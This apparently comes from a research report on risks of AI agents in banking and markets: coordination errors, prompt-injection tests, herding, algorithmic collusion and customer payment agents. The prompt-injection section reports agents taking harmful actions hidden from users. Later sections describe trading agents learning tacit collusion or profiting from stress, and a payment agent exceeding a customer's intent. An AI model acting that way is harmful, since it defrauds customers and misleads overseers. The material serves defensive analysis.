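| Agents that debate one another | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

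The factor of 17.2 in the last column is an estimate, based on the text of the run records, of how much extra work arose from coordination failures. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks over a single agent at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. The error factor also did not predict performance by itself once they accounted for other features of the systems. The comparison still supports having someone or something check the agents' work before combining it, since the unchecked arrangement had the lowest average success. However, a coordinator needed nearly four times as many turns as a single agent to reach about the same average.

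More recent work on newer models is more favourable to large teams. *Agensh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed 19.3% of software tests with one agent and 28.8% with 128. Both had six hours, so the larger team could do far more work in total, whereas Kim and colleagues held the total fixed. The two findings are compatible because extra agents can help a firm that is willing to pay for them. The benefit also depends on the quality of the model. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), larger teams improved the results of GPT-5-mini but made almost no difference to the weaker GPT-5-nano.

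Better models haven't removed inconsistencies between agents. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) divided sets of related bets among different models and measured how far their combined probabilities contradicted one another. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was 39% less inconsistent on average than a panel of mid-range models, but some inconsistency remained in 97.8% of cases. Many of these contradictions were small, but a payment system has to act on one version of the facts, and even a small disagreement over an account number can send money to the wrong account.

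### Errors in a chain, and errors in common

Suppose handling an invoice takes ten steps, each of which is correct 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, the chance that all ten steps are correct is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Out of 10,000 invoices, about 956 would go wrong. Checking after each step greatly reduces this number, but only if the checker can detect the errors. The table below assumes that the checks correct every error they catch. The blind spot is the 60% of errors that the checker always misses because it would have made them itself.

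| Checks after each step | Invoices that go wrong, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 956 |
| One check that catches 90% of errors | 100 |
| Two independent checks that each catch 90% | 10 |
| One check with the blind spot, which catches 90% of other errors | 622 |
| Two checks with the same blind spot | 588 |

A second check prevents 90% of the remaining failures if it is independent of the first, but only about 6% if it has the same blind spot. It costs the same in both cases.

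The 60% is only an illustration, but real models make many of the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites measurements of more than 350 language models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers, which the original researchers attributed to shared architectures. This agreement rate measures something different from the blind spot in the table, because a model can sometimes spot an error in another's answer that it would have made itself. Still, it suggests that a reviewing agent from a different vendor would be less independent than a bank might expect.

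In a November 2026 experiment, *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several documents, then added false information. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, because the other agents could often make up for the mistake. When every agent received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The forged invoice resembles the second case because every agent in the chain relies on it. The largest of the three models, all from the Qwen family, was the most accurate on clean inputs, but its teams lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents shared the false information. These were open models answering encyclopaedia questions, so the exact losses may not carry over to a bank, but the gap between the two conditions appeared in every combination tested.

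Discussion among agents can also make their answers worse. In the forecasting experiment described earlier, one group of agents criticised one another's answers until pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. A reviewing agent should therefore reach its own answer before it reads those of other agents.

### Tests of prompt injection

The largest set of public figures on planted text comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text for an email, file or web page that an agent would read during ordinary work. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action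 and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

The attacks succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. A fraudster outside a bank would know much less, but could send many invoices. The attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, which is another reason to doubt that a second vendor's model would be an independent checker.

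The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best models have become more resistant to attack. The Decoder, drawing on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reports an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

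Such results can change sharply with the setting. In February, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and 41.9% for the low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A bank that processes thousands of invoices a day has an obvious reason to use a cheap model to read them, but that model would be the first to encounter any text an attacker had planted.

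### Remedies and their costs

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on training models to resist attacks, and call for defences in the surrounding system. Banks are familiar with most of the available remedies, but each has drawbacks.

| Remedy | Use in the invoice case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The supplier agent can read the approved list but cannot change it | Staff must maintain more permissions, and some legitimate tasks stall |
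| Separation of duties | The agent that prepares a payment cannot add a payee or release the money | More handovers, each of which can lose information |
| Reversible actions | Payments wait a day before release, and the list keeps its old entries | Suppliers wait longer, and urgent payments need an exception |
| Limits on value | The payment system holds anything above £10,000 for a person | Reviewers' time, and smaller frauds still pass |
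| Logs | The system records every action and its evidence where agents cannot edit them | Storage, protection of sensitive data, and staff to read the records |
| Independent checks | Someone phones the supplier on a number already on file | Delay, wages and false alarms |

The most dependable remedies, like brokers' pre-trade limits, don't rely on a model's judgement. EFR recommends fixed rules that check an agent's action before it takes effect. In one of its examples, a customer-service agent can issue refunds, but ordinary software blocks any refund that would go to a changed account or exceed a set amount. An email cannot override these rules, however it is worded. The limit has to be built into the system that sends the money, unlike the one at Knight Capital, which could not block orders. It should also cover the total for each supplier and each day, or a fraudster can split £18,400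 into several smaller invoices.

Banks traditionally separate duties by requiring two people to complete a large payment, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or join the same fraud. Replacing those people with two copies of one model loses that protection, particularly if the copies share a login and a memory. Separate permissions still help, because a deceived payment agent can do less harm if it cannot add payees. A human approver is more independent, provided they have time to question what the agents propose and are in the habit of doing so.

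Caution can also reduce how much work an agent completes. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised only 8.4% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when planted text was present. An attacker who couldn't steal from a bank might still delay its payments.

Checks don't have to cover everything. Yu and colleagues supplied reference material either to every agent in a team or only to the one their analysis picked out. The selective method used 55% to 60% as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). It was about as accurate with two of the three models but clearly less accurate with the third.

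A bank can also be selective about which invoices it checks by phone. If it handles 600 invoices a day and each call takes ten minutes, checking them all would take 100 staff hours. If 2% of invoices arrive with a new account number, checking only those would take two hours. The other 588 payments would go out without a call to accounts already on the approved list, which is reasonable only if no agent can edit the list.

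## Herding and collusion among AI traders in experiments

A bank can redesign its own chain of agents, but it cannot control agents at other firms, which may be trading in the same market. Suppose agents at ten funds start selling an airline's shares on the same morning. They may all have read the same report on fuel prices and reached the same conclusion, which is correlated behaviour. Some may have had good reasons to keep the shares but sold because they saw others selling, which is herding. In algorithmic collusion, the agents would have learned from long experience that they all earn more if each sells slowly and keeps the price up for the others.

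Herding, correlated behaviour and collusion can look alike on a trading screen, but an experimenter can tell them apart. Hiding other traders' orders stops herding but leaves correlated behaviour unchanged. Giving each agent a different report reduces correlated behaviour. Collusion that rests on threats breaks down when agents meet only once, because no agent can later punish a rival for trading too much.

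### Why similar orders don't cancel out

Suppose N traders each place an order, with purchases counted as positive and sales as negative. Each trader's order averages zero over time and has a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely a quantity varies, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a swing.) Let r be the correlation between any two traders' orders, from 0 for unrelated orders to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the total is then

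N + N(N − 1)r.

The first N comes from the traders' separate variation, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of traders adds r. With 100 traders and r = 0.3, the variance is 100 + 9,900 × 0.3 = 3,070, so the standard deviation is about 55, compared with 10 if there were no correlation.

| Number of traders | Typical imbalance, r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
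| 100 | 10 | 33 | 55 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 318 | 548 | 1,000 |

Unrelated orders mostly cancel out, so ten times as many traders produce an imbalance only about three times as large. With a correlation of 0.3 between orders, the same increase in traders makes the imbalance almost ten times as large. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the imbalance among 1,000 traders ten times what it would be if they acted independently.

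By the same formula, a group of N correlated traders is equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. A hundred traders with r = 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and adding more traders cannot raise this number above 1/r. Real models can be more correlated than this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security failures in experimental trading systems, cites an estimate that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair was equally correlated, that implies an r of nearly 0.7.

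A large imbalance isn't necessarily harmful. If the traders are right about the airline, their similar orders will bring its share price to the correct level sooner. The formula treats r as fixed, but traders who disagree on most days may agree on a day of alarming news, when the imbalance matters most.

### Cascades and what the theory proves

Correlation determines how large the first wave of orders is, but that wave may set off others, as it did among the bond funds. Suppose each sale triggers n further sales on average. One initial sale leads to n more, those lead to n², and so on. For n below 1, the expected total is

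1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n).

With n = 0.5, one sale leads to a total of two. With n = 0.8 the total is five, and with n = 0.9 it is ten. Raising n from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore doubles the total selling from any shock, even though each sale triggers only slightly more selling than before, so a market can become much more fragile without looking very different from day to day. At n = 1 or above, the sum has no finite value, and selling continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as new buyers or a trading pause. It is hard to measure n in advance because it depends on how many buyers are in the market. The selling program in the flash crash would have triggered far fewer further sales on a morning with plenty of buyers.

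*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical paper by two economists in the Federal Reserve System, studies a "fleet" of agents built on one underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee prove that the shared model sets a minimum for the fleet's average loss in the worst cases, one that adding agents never lowers. They also model cascades as a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the chance of another, and derive the threshold at which a cascade sustains itself. For fleets with several kinds of agent, they replace the single number n with a table of how strongly each kind triggers the others.

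Their work also links herding to correlation. If agents defer to one another more under stress, the fleet's behaviour becomes correlated even without a common shock. Two agents that reach opposite conclusions on a quiet day could act the same way in a crisis, and a test run on the quiet day would miss that correlation.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot remove the floor, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before trouble starts. The proofs behind the strongest version of this claim concern irreversible harm, and they depend mainly on the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. This assumption fits a payment that nobody can recall, but fits share trading less well, since exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash. All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative, and Nagaraj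 and Lee describe calibration against real deployments as the central open problem. The theory therefore shows what would follow from a high r or n, but experiments are needed to measure them.

### Herding by AI agents and by professionals

In the most direct comparison so far, AI agents herded less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

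In the experiment, a share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders take turns. Each receives a private signal, white for a high value or blue for a low one, which is right 70% of the time. A trader can buy one share, sell one or do nothing. Everyone sees each trade, and the price then moves to the value implied by the trades so far. Before seeing their signal, traders state what they would do for each colour, which shows whether they would ignore the signal.

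If the first trader buys, the price rises to 70. For a second trader with a blue signal, the good news from that purchase and the equally strong bad news from the signal cancel out. This leaves a value of 50, which is below the price, so the trader should sell. In this version, traders should always follow their own signals because the price already reflects the information from earlier trades.

The AI agents followed both signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In a second version, where the price moves more slowly because the market maker doesn't know whether any news has arrived, the figures were 97% and 51%. Across the two versions, the agents made the same trade regardless of their signal in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

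The agents' explanations make this less reassuring, because the agents avoided herding partly by failing to learn from earlier trades. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the agent worked out the share's value from its own signal alone. After two purchases, for example, the price is about 84. A third trader with a white signal, which is good news, should value the share at about 93 and buy. An agent that ignores the earlier trades values it at 70 and sells. In the first version, whenever agents traded against one of their signals, they did so in this contrarian way.

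That failure cost them money in the second version, where the price lags behind the news and following others can be the best choice. Herding would have been profitable in just over a third of decisions, but the agents never herded. When Hansen and Lee told them when herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Real firms can't tell their agents the right answer in this way, but every firm will try to make its agents more profitable. If herding is profitable, those efforts could train the agents out of their reluctance to follow the crowd.

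In one variation, Hansen and Lee changed the colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and said so in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the wrong trade every time, buying on bad news and selling on good. Its copies behaved alike because each made the same mistake separately, not because they followed one another. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected, and Nova Pro mostly was too, so a market that mixed the four models would have had some traders on the other side.

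These models were old by late 2026. The experiment also gave each agent its own private signal, whereas agents at rival funds often read the same news, so a low rate of herding here is weak evidence of how similar their trades would be in practice. Hansen and Lee say they did not study what happens when many firms rely on one model.

### Withdrawals from an investment fund

A fall in share prices attracts some buyers, but a run on a fund gives every investor a reason to leave at once. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor in such a run in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper. One was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. The other used Q-learning, a simpler method that keeps a score for each action, usually picks the action with the higher score, and updates the score after every result.

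The simulated fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose whether to withdraw. Withdrawing pays 1 for certain. Staying pays more if the fund's investments do well, but the fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and the remaining investors bear the cost. If W investors withdraw, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 investors leave, and only 0.79 if the other 29 all do. Both "everyone stays" and "everyone leaves" are therefore stable, because in each case no single investor gains by switching. This holds for values of θ from 0.5 to about 0.77. Below that range every investor should leave, and above it every investor should stay.

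After 500,000 rounds of practice, the Q-learning agents coordinated well, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above. The language-model agents agreed when θ was very low or very high but split in between. They all received identical instructions and ran with the randomness setting at zero, yet some acted on the assumption that the others would stay and some on the worst case. Copies of one model can therefore disagree when a problem has several defensible answers. This limits the danger of a perfectly synchronised run but makes the outcome harder for a regulator to predict.

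Anand and colleagues then introduced default risk. The fund had previously paid a return that depended on θ, but now it paid the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was the same, and the language-model agents behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning agents, however, learned to withdraw far too often, even when staying was clearly better.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone else stays, so that staying pays 1.6 on average. After each round in which an agent stays, it sets its score for staying to 90% of the old score plus 10% of the latest payoff. Five defaults in a row reduce a score of 1.6 to 0.94, which is below the certain payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The chance of this in any given five rounds is 1 in 3,125, so it will probably happen several times over thousands of rounds. The agent then withdraws, and it collects the evidence that would correct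 its mistake only through occasional experiments, which become rarer over time. Its withdrawals also reduce the payoff for agents that stay, which makes them more likely to withdraw too. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

In a further test, each investor saw only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. This made the language-model agents more consistent, because they all adopted the same kind of rule, withdrawing if the estimate was below a certain level. The Q-learning agents again withdrew too much when the estimates were noisy, although some stayed.

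The instructions gave the language model the payoff formula and every number in it, except θ in this last test. Economists have written about this kind of game for decades, and DeepSeek's R1 seems to have recognised it. An agent in a real run would face rumours, a fund manager's reassurances and an unknown number of other investors. The hot stove effect seems more likely to carry over to real markets, because it comes from the learning rule. A firm that trained an algorithm on past market data could get an agent that withdraws at the first hint of default, and every other firm that used the same method might get one too.

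### Better models and shared information

These experiments used one language model at a time or averaged over several. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* instead measured how similarly different models trade. The researchers, from MIT and Harvard, gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which differed in the gap between a share's price and its value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They subtracted the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap, because that part helps to correct the price, and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models.

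The remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs of more capable models, on both general measures of capability. Scores on one of these, a test of knowledge and reasoning, together with whether the models shared a provider, explained 58% of the variation in similarity between pairs. Averaging over any number of such models would leave a variance of at least 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. That implies a correlation (r) of nearly 0.5 between models, so even a very large group would reduce variance only about as much as two independent traders.

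Sharing a provider made no significant difference, and the researchers conclude that buying models from more companies would not address the main cause of the correlation. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because their list has only two models from each of four providers, so at most four of the 21 pairs could have shared a provider. The pairs are also not independent, because each model appears in six of them.

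The method probably inflated the correlation in two ways. The researchers averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, which removes much of the random variation that would make live trades differ. They also subtracted only the response to the price gap, so the remainder includes sensible reactions to the analysts' opinions. Strong models may have been more alike partly because they all read the scenario correctly, while weaker ones misread it in different ways. The similarity can still be harmful, because agents that all sell for the same good reason still have to find buyers.

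To see the effect on prices, the researchers simulated a market for one share. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through, and fell to $90 two-thirds of the way through. Language-model agents gradually replaced "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. The more agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, for every model tested. When all the traders were agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously when the price was wrong.

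The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. This reversed the agents' effect on prices. In a market of only agents, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order had moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but with the false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so.

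The reversal is real, but it occurred in a severe test. The agents read commentary with instructions to trade on the lower estimate, every source agreed, and they could not learn from the market that the information was false. A person who believed it would also have valued a $120 share at less than $100 and sold. The result therefore reflects shared false information more than any peculiarity of language models. As with the forged invoice, the danger comes from a source that every agent trusts. Someone who wants to move a market full of agents could target the few news feeds that most of them read.

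The market simulations also used one model at a time, and only three in total. They show that similar agents can help or harm a market depending on what they read, but not that markets become less stable as models improve, which would require comparing models at many levels of capability.

### How algorithms learn to collude

The agents in these experiments followed information, good or bad, whereas colluding agents hold back from using what they know. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several Q-learning traders know more than everyone else about an asset's value. Noise traders also take part, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders but not who placed them. The informed traders cannot communicate and are not programmed to cooperate.

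Traders can earn more by colluding than by competing. Suppose two informed traders know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price both pay by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price reaches $106.67 and each earns about $11,100. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $105 and each earns $12,500. But each is tempted to cheat, because a trader who buys 3,750 shares while the other still buys 2,500 earns about $14,100.

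| What the two traders do | Price | Profit of trader A | Profit of trader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $106.67 | $11,100 | $11,100 |
| Both hold back | $105.00 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| A cheats while B holds back | $106.25 | $14,100 | $9,400 |

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways the algorithms keep their profits above the competitive level. One is a price trigger. Each algorithm learns to trade with restraint as long as the price stays close to what it would be if all of them did so. If the price moves too far from that level, the algorithm treats the move as a sign of cheating and trades aggressively for a while. In the example, cheating gains about $1,600 once but costs about $1,400 in every later round of competition, so a punishment of two rounds is enough to deter it. The trigger works only if the price reveals cheating. When noise traders place large orders, the algorithms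 cannot tell whether those orders or cheating moved the price, so the threat of punishment no longer deters cheating.

The other route needs no threats. Larger orders bring larger swings in profit. Suppose noise traders push the price up by another $10. The trader who bought 3,750 shares loses about $23,400, whereas if both traders had held back, each would have lost $12,500. The larger order is still better on average, but an algorithm that tries it during a bad spell gives it a low score and stops trying it. Because all the algorithms learn the same way, they all become too cautious, and their joint caution raises their profits. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity" and found that it persists in noisy markets where the price trigger fails. As Anand and colleagues point out, it resembles the hot stove effect, except that excessive caution was profitable for the traders and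 costly for the fund's investors.

Both routes make prices less informative, because the informed traders' orders reflect less of what they know. In the example, the good news is worth $10, and the price rises by half of that under collusion, compared with two thirds under competition. The market can also become less liquid, meaning it is harder to trade without moving the price. The extra profit comes from the people on the other side of the trades, who sell at $105 instead of the $106.67 they would have received under competition. Unlike a crash, this harm could continue for years without a day of sharp price moves, so a supervisor who looked only for volatility would miss it.

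Similar evidence comes from outside share trading, in studies of sellers who set product prices. Anand and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learning sellers reliably learned to keep prices high, and a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents did so too. Collusion is easier in this setting than in a financial market because rivals can see each other's prices directly.

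### Agents that profit from stress

A trader can also gain from disorder. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that advanced trading models might learn that periods of stress bring larger profits, and then act to make such periods more likely. For example, an agent might earn money from the gap between buying and selling prices, which widened 26-fold at the worst moment of the flash crash. If the agent's training rewards only profit, and it discovers that withdrawing its own orders helps to widen the gap, it could learn to withdraw them whenever the market looks weak, even if nobody at the firm asked it to destabilise the market.

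For this to happen, the agent would have to be large enough to affect the market, lose no more on its existing holdings than it gains, and encounter enough market stress to learn from it. Real crises are rare, so an agent that learned only from live trading would see few. A firm that trained its agent in simulated crises, as a sensible precaution, would give it many more chances to learn how to profit from them. None of the language-model experiments above tested this, because their agents did not learn from one session to the next.

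Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, has been its most prominent speaker on the subject. His speech at the University of Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), discussed "deep trading agents", algorithms that learn to trade using deep neural networks. He expected them to make markets more efficient in good times but said they might produce an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market", according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. He wanted firms to train and test such agents alongside other agents before using them, which the bond funds had not done.

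Hall also wanted every trading algorithm to have internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he argued that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one should answer for any harm that results from the difference. These were his personal views, not the Bank's. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

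By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, as well as amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision, the willingness of some traders to buy when others need to sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). This is consistent with what he told Parliament a year earlier, because he was describing what agents could do as they spread. The experiments give some support to each part of the warning, but the evidence on collusion comes mainly from Q-learning, and the evidence on language models is mainly about correlated behaviour.

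### From simulated markets to real ones

In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was simulating the risks of AI with partners abroad and would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes one such simulation, run with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, in *Project Logos* (2026). The project places language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compares their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The aim is to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated, how they respond to stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. A BIS poster lists a working prototype and a report as the planned outputs. In June 2026 BIS listed the project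 as ongoing and gave no results.

Until such results arrive, anyone applying the existing experiments to real markets has to allow for their simplified trading rules. In Hansen and Lee's market, each trader buys or sells a single share and never borrows. Real funds borrow, and a fall in prices can force them to sell, which would raise n. In the MIT and Harvard simulation, the price responds to the average order, so more agents don't bring more money into the market. The simulation shows what happens when agents replace other traders, but not when they add to total trading volume.

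Collusion learned through long repetition is plausible among fast algorithms that constantly trade against the same rivals, but much less so among funds that adjust their portfolios weekly. Completing 500,000 rounds would take about a month of trading days at one decision per second, but about 2,000 years at one decision per trading day. However, firms do much of their training offline, and agents that never trade against each other could learn the same excessive caution from the same simulator.

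The value of using different models is still uncertain. The colour experiment shows that a second model can avoid a mistake that every copy of the first one makes, while the MIT and Harvard study suggests that strong models from different companies share many tendencies. Both can be true because models can share some errors and not others. Agents at real firms also differ in their instructions, data and goals. A pension fund that needs income in twenty years and a hedge fund that needs a profit within days may place opposite orders even if they run the same model on the same news. These differences between models and between agents lower r, but no published measurement shows by how much in live trading.

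Human traders could help for a similar reason. The noise traders in the simulations never notice that a share worth $120 is selling for $95, whereas a professional would notice and buy. That would weaken the effect of the false commentary, provided the professionals had enough money and trusted their own information. In the flash crash, many potential buyers stayed out of the market or could take on only limited holdings. The London professionals also followed the crowd more than the AI agents did, and people who ask a chatbot for advice before trading may come to share the agents' view.

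Firms' own limits make single failures smaller, but most experiments leave them out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that none of the academic trading systems it rated included the controls that market rules require. Brokers' pre-trade limits would stop some of these systems' behaviour, but limits can also synchronise agents. In the MIT and Harvard simulation, different models behaved alike mainly because their agents started with similar portfolios, so they ran out of cash or reached their maximum holdings at about the same time. If every firm used the same level for the stop limits that Hall recommends, their agents would all stop buying at the same time. Setting different levels would keep most of the protection and avoid some of that risk.

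## AI agents that move deposits and make payments

Bank customers are now getting their own AI agents, and a bank has much less control over these than over the agents it runs itself. The bank didn't choose the model, can't see its instructions, and may not know that a program has logged in instead of the customer.

### What a customer's agent can do in 2026

The most detailed British study is *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that the FCA's board commissioned and published in July. It sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the human still has to do. For a savings account, an agent at the first level explains the terms. At the second, it works with the customer to compare accounts, and at the third, it draws up a plan for switching and asks about preferences. At the fourth, it prepares the transfer and the customer approves it. At the fifth, it moves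 the money by itself, within limits set beforehand, and leaves a log for the customer to read.

Most people are still near the bottom of this scale. In the review's survey of 5,026 UK adults, about 16% of those who had dealt with their finances used AI for it, mainly for information or suggestions. But the products are moving up. Mills cites the US broker Robinhood's announcement that it is open to agents. Cryptocurrency companies have gone further, with payment systems that let agents spend stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency) without waiting for a person. Agents have made more than 138 million transactions through one such system, Coinbase's x402, according to *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026). That figure doesn't measure the size of those transactions.

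Customers usually still have to approve ordinary bank payments themselves. UK and EU rules require two proofs of identity for most online payments, such as a password and a tap on a registered phone. An agent can fill in the payment details, but the customer has to complete these checks. Exemptions for small payments, regular payments and trusted payees let an agent make some payments alone. In the US, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller was still setting out the remaining steps towards agentic commerce in September (Daly, 2026, *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*).

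Some agents are reaching bank accounts anyway. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech in Milan on 16 November, another governor, Michael Barr (2026), said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not verify who the agents were, whether the customer had consented, or whether the action matched the customer's instructions, so some of the agents may have been doing what their owners wanted. Barr did not say how many accounts were affected, as Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) pointed out.

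### One payment from instruction to refund

Mills gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to book a standard fare on a train from London to Cardiff that evening. Suppose the customer also sets a limit of £120. The agent finds an £85 ticket on a resale site, accepts a pre-ticked £20 "flexibility package" that the customer would never have bought, and pays £105.

| Step | What should happen | Where it becomes unclear |
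|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The customer sets the task and its limits | "A standard fare" doesn't settle whether extras are allowed |
| Identity | The agent proves which customer it acts for | An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer, or like a thief |
| Authorisation | The bank checks the payment against the customer's permission | The permission covers a kind of payment, and the customer has never seen this one |
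| Execution | The money moves, and the bank records the agent, the permission and the payment | The customer may learn of the payment only afterwards |
| Dispute and refund | The customer complains, and whoever is at fault pays | The customer, bank, AI company and ticket site can all blame one another |

The customer's consent to the mandate may not extend to the payment that was authorised. The customer agreed to a ticket and a price limit, the agent agreed to the package, and the bank saw a valid permission and an amount below £120. A lower limit would not have solved this, because it can block the right ticket and still let through a bad one. The problem grows when the mandate runs for months. An agent that manages someone's savings might make thousands of small decisions, and Mills warns that a single act of consent at the start may not cover them. The customer could lose money for some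 time before noticing.

Identity is a more tractable problem. Payment companies are developing "agent tokens", digital credentials that tie a payment to a particular agent and to the customer's consent. But Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders told a conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. A fraud system that looks for inhuman speed or an unfamiliar device would flag many legitimate agents, and relaxing it to admit them would also let some thieves through.

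The customer's chance of a refund depends heavily on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, but it has no such duty when a customer authorises a payment and later regrets it. The £20 package seems to count as authorised, since the agent acted within its permission. It is harder to say whether the payment is authorised if an attacker has used prompt injection to send the £105 to a fake ticket site, because the customer authorised the agent but nobody on the customer's side chose that payee. US rules generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, but it is not obvious that a program counts as a "person" here.

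Mills suggests who might be liable under each of five arrangements, which differ in who controls the agent. These suggestions are possibilities for discussion, not a statement of current law.

| Who controls the agent | Who might be liable |
|---|---|
| Maker of the phone's operating system | Mainly the financial provider, perhaps with a share for the phone platform |
| AI company, through its app | The financial provider, and the AI company for its own part as go-between |
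| Bank, through its app | The bank |
| Customer, who chooses an independent agent | The customer for where the agent sends the business, the provider for carrying out the transaction |
| Comparison or aggregator service | The aggregator for where it sends the business, the provider for carrying out the transaction |

Mills argues that an independent agent could best protect customers from manipulative sales tactics, because no seller controls it. But customers who choose one might also have to bear the cost of its bad choices. A bank's own agent offers the clearest route to a refund, but the bank has the strongest incentive to have it recommend the bank's products. Few customers can weigh this trade-off. Only about two in five people who use general-purpose chatbots for financial advice correctly identify how much protection they have.

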